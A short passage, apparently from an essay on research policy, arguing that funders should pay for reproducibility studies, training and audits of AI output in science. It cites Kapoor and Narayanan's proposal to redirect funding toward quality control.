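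Research funders have the best reason to pay for checks, because they finance both the original study and the later ones that an error would waste. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest moving part of the money for AI in science into training, reproducibility studies and quality control. Funders could also require an audit of any AI output that other researchers are likely to reuse, and cover it in the grant so that authors do not have to choose between checking their work and finishing it.
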